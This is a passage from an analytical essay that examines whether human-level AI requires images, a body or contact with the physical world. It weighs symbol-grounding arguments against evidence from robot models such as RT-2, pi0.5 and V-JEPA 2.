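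Games that models play by sight provide some evidence. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen, and that it beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ends. These are demonstrations rather than controlled tests, and the model may already have known something about both games, since the internet is full of guides to *Pokémon* and *Slay the Spire 2* is the sequel to a well-known game. But the demonstrations show that a model can act on what it sees over a long and partly unpredictable series of moves, which the ARC scores don't establish.

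Training on images might also have helped models solve the puzzles given as numbers, though we can't tell from the scores. In experiments by Buzeta and colleagues, a small network learned from pictures to match items by content, and carried this over to text. This ability would be useful for tracking objects on a grid. Researchers could test whether image training helps by giving the puzzles as numbers to paired models like those in the Meta studies, although with 2.3 billion parameters these would probably solve too few puzzles for a difference to show.

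## Does general intelligence need contact with the physical world?

A puzzle grid loses nothing when someone writes it out as numbers, so a model can solve it without seeing it. Benjamin Spiegel, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks that mending a car or untying a knot is different. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, his essay in The Gradient, he argues that training huge models on more and more modalities will fail, at least in the near term, to produce human-level general intelligence. He has four premises:

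1. Many physical problems can't be reduced to manipulating symbols, so solving them takes some model of the physical world.
2. Predicting the next token teaches a network rules of thumb about symbols instead of such a model.
3. Separate encoders and decoders scatter the meaning of a concept across the system.
4. Training on human data teaches a network to copy human concepts, and it doesn't learn to form its own.

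He concludes that developers should start with a system that acts in an environment, and let any special handling of text or images emerge from that.

### Sweeping a floor with pen and paper

Spiegel points out that two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. He infers that sweeping requires a conception of the world beyond what people can put into words.

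The premise that sweeping a floor takes more than manipulating symbols should be judged by what it takes to decide how to move the broom, since a brain can't sweep without arms either. A robot's computer receives camera images as numbers, does calculations on them, and sends numbers to the motors. If those calculations count as manipulating symbols, the premise is false of every robot that works. If only words count as symbols, the premise is plausible, because no description gives the position of every crumb. But that is an argument against training on text alone, and it favours adding modalities.

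Other kinds of sensory data may be more useful additions than pictures. In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University notes that most demonstrations of walking robots use no camera. The robots rely on proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are, and some can do backflips with it. People likewise find keys in a pocket by touch. Ramanan still values vision because it carries much more information about the surroundings than other senses do.

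The second premise is about what networks learn from text. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people reject it because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. Spiegel describes how a system could reject it without knowing anything about size, by putting "the fridge" and "the apple" in their own grammatical categories, with a rule that allows only the apple to be inside the fridge. With enough text, a network could learn such a rule for every sensible sentence, and he conjectures that language models do something like this.

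The number of rules is a problem for this conjecture. With 10,000 nouns, "X is in Y" has almost 100 million combinations, most of which no one has ever written. A network that stored one rough size for each noun would need only 10,000 numbers and could also judge new combinations. Spiegel himself expects networks to learn whatever is easiest, and the sizes are easier to learn than the rules. But a list of sizes is not enough to predict what happens when someone drops an apple.

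Some evidence suggests that text-only models learn compact structures of this kind. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3, given a few colour names with their red, green and blue values, could produce suitable values for other colour names. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite evidence that a model trained on Othello moves keeps track of the board, whereas Spiegel points to the model's faulty rules. They can both be right, since a network might work out the board using rules that fail in unusual games. Spiegel's better point is that a list of moves fully determines the state of an Othello board, but no text fully determines the state of a kitchen.

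### Joining the senses and forming concepts

The third premise is a criticism of how developers join modalities. CLIP pushes a picture's embedding towards that of its caption, although one picture can have many good captions, and people can carry out one instruction with many different movements. Later models are less strict, but Spiegel objects that they still treat text and images as separate streams. He proposes one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. He suspects that vision-language models miscount the letters in a word partly because they can't see what they write. This doesn't count against multimodality itself, since his system would handle just as many kinds of data.

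Experiments on unified models support his observation more than his remedy. In the tests with invented faces and yellow objects, models could draw things they mostly couldn't describe, so meaning can evidently be scattered even when modalities share weights. These networks still had some separate parts, so a fully merged one might do better. However, Meta's researchers found that reserving some weights for each modality helped.

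Ramanan shares part of the complaint, saying that most multimodal models are models of one modality with adapters added later. But he concludes that developers should train on raw streams from many senses at once, including touch. Different senses give partly independent views of the same world, which can make learning much more efficient.

In support of the fourth premise, Spiegel points out that humanity refined its concepts over hundreds of thousands of years, while models learn only from the result. One reply is that people also inherit nearly all their concepts, such as "Tuesday" and "mortgage", rather than working them out from experience.

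Models can also pick up a new concept quickly. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 experiment with an agent in a virtual room. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object, received the text "This is a dax", and could then pick up a dax on request. In a more recent example, GPT-6 Astra's notes on unknown games record rules that nobody had explained to it. But Spiegel asks for durable concepts, and playing a game doesn't change Astra's weights. Astra would have to work out the same rules again next time unless the surrounding software had saved the notes.

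### A dictionary without a first language

Spiegel's doubts about language models go back to the older question of how a word or an internal state can be about anything. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do, but someone with no first language would go from one meaningless symbol to the next forever. Harnad argues that a computer that only manipulates symbols is like the learner with no first language, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

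In Harnad's solution, a system first forms icons, which are copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. Icons are enough for judging how alike two things look. The system then learns detectors that keep only the features that distinguish, for example, horses from donkeys, and attaches a name to each category. Finally, it combines the names. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes and inherits their grounding. A person who knew horses and stripes could use this definition to recognise a zebra at first sight.

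Harnad argues that pictures alone don't supply meaning. He writes that an icon of a horse no more means "horse" than the image in a camera does. Even a system that reliably detects horses is only labeling them until it can use the label in statements.

The zebra experiment by Gideoni and colleagues comes close to testing whether grounding is inherited in this way. Their models' training data included captioned photographs of horses, but the models still mostly failed to name zebras. The "striped giraffe" suggests that the model had some of the parts but combined them wrongly.

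### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the problem to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander.

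The octopus manages small talk. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!" Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" to the things they name. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar message, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

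The prediction that such a system would be detected has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answered questions of this sort plausibly. They therefore changed the story so that the islanders never notice the switch, and asked whether the messages would mean anything in that case.

A lesser-known example by Bender and Koller is more relevant to multimodal models. A model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller consider this test unfair because the training data never linked words to things. By the same reasoning, they accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to most vision-language models, which are trained on such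 pairs.

Passive exposure may not be enough for children to learn a language. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German, even though it had pictures as well as sound. Toddlers learn an object's name better when an adult is paying attention to the same object. But language models have become fluent without shared attention, so what children need may not be necessary for every learner.

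### Are pictures or a body necessary for reference?

Part of the dispute comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use in several ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements to do with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
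| Communicative | What the other speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. Harnad's own solution has the same problem, since a stored image of a dog also needs something that makes it about dogs.

They set two conditions for reference, drawing on theories of representation like the one Landau and Keren use. A system's internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to through a causal chain. The system must also have a history of learning or selection that gives the state a function it can fail to perform, because a representation must be able to be wrong.

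Text-only models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts can still be about it because they heard of it from others, who had also heard of it from someone else. A language model is one more link in this chain. As for the second condition, developers often train models on human rankings of their answers, with truthfulness among the criteria. This training gives a model the function of saying true things, so a false answer counts as a failure.

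On this view, a text-only model may refer to dogs, while CLIP, which has processed millions of pictures of them, does not. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière find nothing in that training that gives it a function concerning the world. They reach a similar conclusion about SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model broke down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The language model was connected to a robot, but nobody trained it on whether the robot succeeded. Images and a body are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

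Their contrast between CLIP and chatbots is hard to maintain. They suggest that a network trained on Othello moves acquires the job of following the rules, because that is the best way to predict the moves. By the same logic, CLIP should acquire the job of detecting dogs, because that is the best way to match captions with photographs of dogs. The chatbot's job is also less clear than they suggest. People can reward only what they believe to be true, so training may give the chatbot the job of sounding right to them. Neither objection undermines the weaker claim that reference doesn't require pictures.

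### What a thousand photographs add to "nettle"

A text-only model can say that nettles sting, that cooking removes the sting and that people make soup from them, but it can't pick out a nettle in a row of plants. It might be able to if its developers added an image encoder and trained it on a thousand captioned photographs. Being able to match the word to the plant would be a real gain, and it is the ability that the octopus lacked.

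White dead-nettles have leaves that look much like those of stinging nettles, but they don't sting. Photographs show the leaves and flowers but not the sting, which matters most to anyone walking through nettles, so a multimodal model learns about the sting only from text. Someone blind from birth might know nettles by touch and smell, and we wouldn't say that the word "nettle" means nothing to them. Photographs therefore give the model another way to identify nettles, but they aren't what makes the word refer to the plant. It is hard to say what a photograph would show for words like "unless" or "owe".

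Contact with the physical world gives a learner corrections that nobody had to prepare. A gardener who grabs a stinging plant by mistake feels the error at once, but a model that mislabels a photograph can be corrected only if someone has labelled the photograph correctly. This is a better reason for wanting such contact than the idea that words have no meaning without it.

It is also unclear what reference would tell us about intelligence. Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to claim that referential grounding is evidence of understanding, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't. Harnad made a similar concession in a 1990 footnote. He wrote that grounding is a problem for theories of the mind, and that if ungrounded symbols could produce all the performance AI researchers want, nobody would need to ground them. He still suspected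 that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics. *Language Writ Large* (2024) makes a related distinction between two versions of the Turing test. A machine passes the first if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, and the second if it also matches what people can do with things in the world.

### How a robot's movements become outputs

Robots are therefore a practical test of the argument. Spiegel notes that developers could scale up language and image models because huge amounts of text and pictures already existed, but that no such supply of data from bodies exists. Vision-language-action models are an attempt to make up for this shortage with what a model has learned from the web.

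Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) describes the model that made the approach well known. At each step, the model outputs how far the robot's gripper should move, turn and open. The developers divided the range of each quantity into 256 equal intervals, so that the model could output an interval's number as a token, just as it outputs a word. For example, if the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres left or right in one step, each interval covers about 0.08 centimetres. A move of 3 centimetres to the right then falls in interval 166, counting from zero, because (3 + 10)/20 × 256 is 166.4. Newer models often generate a short series of movements together using flow matching, a method also used in image generators.

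RT-2 learned from robot demonstrations and from web images and text at the same time. It succeeded in 62 percent of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which was not built on a large vision-language model. It chose a rock when asked for something that could serve as a hammer. It could apply movements from the robot demonstrations, such as picking things up, to objects it had never handled, but the web data did not teach it any new movements.

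### New homes, new bodies and a shifted camera

A later paper, *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The developers combined about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks with data from other robots and from the web. Leaving out the web data hurt performance most when the robot had to deal with unfamiliar kinds of objects, while leaving out the other robots' data hurt it more widely. The effect of the web data fits the pattern in RT-2, where such data mostly helped the robot recognise what to act on.

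Skills can also carry over between robot bodies. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. A version of RT-2 trained on the pooled data was about three times as successful as the original at skills that only a different robot had demonstrated. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported, using its own examples, that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could perform tasks on a humanoid robot that its training had shown only on a pair of table-mounted arms. Pictures and text alone would not have revealed this kind of generality.

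Models can also fail when their tasks change slightly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, then made modest changes such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position. Success fell from 95 percent to below 30. If random movements would never succeed, the measure of dependence $D$ is at least 0.68. Rewording the instructions made little difference because the models often ignored them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with scores above 90 percent fell to zero under its changes. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with another object.

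These models had trained on a small number of nearly identical scenes, so memorising the movements was an easy way to succeed. The results reflect that training more than what a model can learn from a hundred homes. They still support Spiegel's general point that a network learns a model of the world only when no easier method works. Having a body doesn't change that, since the models in these tests controlled an arm, though only a simulated one, and still took a shortcut.

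They were not trained on the results of their actions. A model that learns by copying demonstrations is penalised when its movement differs from the demonstrator's, whether or not it completes the task. Physical Intelligence later trained $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) partly on the model's own successes and failures. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, training on outcomes also gives the model a function in the world, which SayCan's language model never had.

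### Learning over a visual lifetime

Even $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ learned in rounds, with engineers collecting its attempts and retraining it. In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Yuki Asano says he wants a visual system that instead learns continuously from what it sees, without labels, repeated passes over old data or advance knowledge of which tasks will matter. He hopes updating it would take about as much energy as a light bulb uses, whereas retraining today takes as much as a city.

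Asano doubts that one uniform network can keep changing and remain stable, so he proposes several parts that learn at different speeds. One turns the visual stream into objects, surfaces and motion. Another tracks where things are and distinguishes changes the observer causes from changes in the world. A memory stores information over different timescales, and an interface makes all this available to robots and people. Language comes last, as a way to query and teach a system that already represents depth, containment and persistence.

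Current networks are badly suited to learning this way, because they tend to lose earlier abilities when the training data change, as Meta's models did. A system that learned from a continuous stream would face this problem constantly. Asano proposes a research programme but offers no results showing that it would work better. He also admits that scaling up video generators is a reasonable bet for practical purposes.

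In the same white paper, David Fouhey of New York University questions the usual comparison of models with toddlers. He agrees that models need too much supervision, but thinks the more important lesson of recent years is that data can solve more problems than researchers expected, and that surprisingly little data is sometimes enough. If that continues, a model retrained every month might be good enough for most purposes. It would still be a poor guide to a kitchen that someone rearranged this morning, unless it could store the change in some form of memory.

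### Predicting the world without drawing it

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, agrees with Spiegel that predicting tokens is the wrong foundation, but he still thinks intelligence should be built on prediction. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that an intelligent system needs a world model that predicts how the world will change and what effects the system's own actions will have. The system can then use this model to test plans before acting.

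He also argues against predicting every pixel. In a video of a tree on a windy day, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a model that tries wastes its capacity. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts the embedding of what comes next. If $x$ is the video so far, $a$ an action, $y$ what follows, $E$ the encoder and $P$ the predictor, training reduces the error

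$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert$$

The encoder can represent a tree without representing its leaves. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same embedding, which would carry no information about the videos, so training needs a safeguard. A common one is to compute $E(y)$ with a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal and compares it with the predicted results of many possible movements. Suppose an embedding were a single number, with the goal at 5, and three movements led to predictions of 3, 4.6 and 7. The program would choose the second movement, whose prediction is closest to the goal, then carry it out, look again and repeat.

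*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real robots. The researchers trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. The system then controlled arms in two laboratories that had not contributed any training data, where it picked up objects and put them down in the right place 65 to 80 percent of the time. The tasks were short and used simple objects, the goals had to be given as pictures, and the camera's position affected the results.

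After training on more than a century of video, the system needed less than three days of robot data to make its predictions useful for control. This suggests that contact with the physical world may be necessary, but that a model can learn much of what it needs by watching. The result counts against the strongest version of Spiegel's view, in which interaction has to come first. It doesn't show that the same method would work for repairing a car.

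Ramanan doubts LeCun's method, but not world models themselves. He expects image and video generators to make separate training in embedding space unnecessary, because they keep improving with more data and industry is investing heavily in them. Both approaches have weaknesses. A generator models irrelevant details such as leaves, and it may be penalised very little for letting a small circle pass through the wall of a maze. A JEPA can ignore the leaves, but nothing in its basic training objective guarantees that it will represent the circle.
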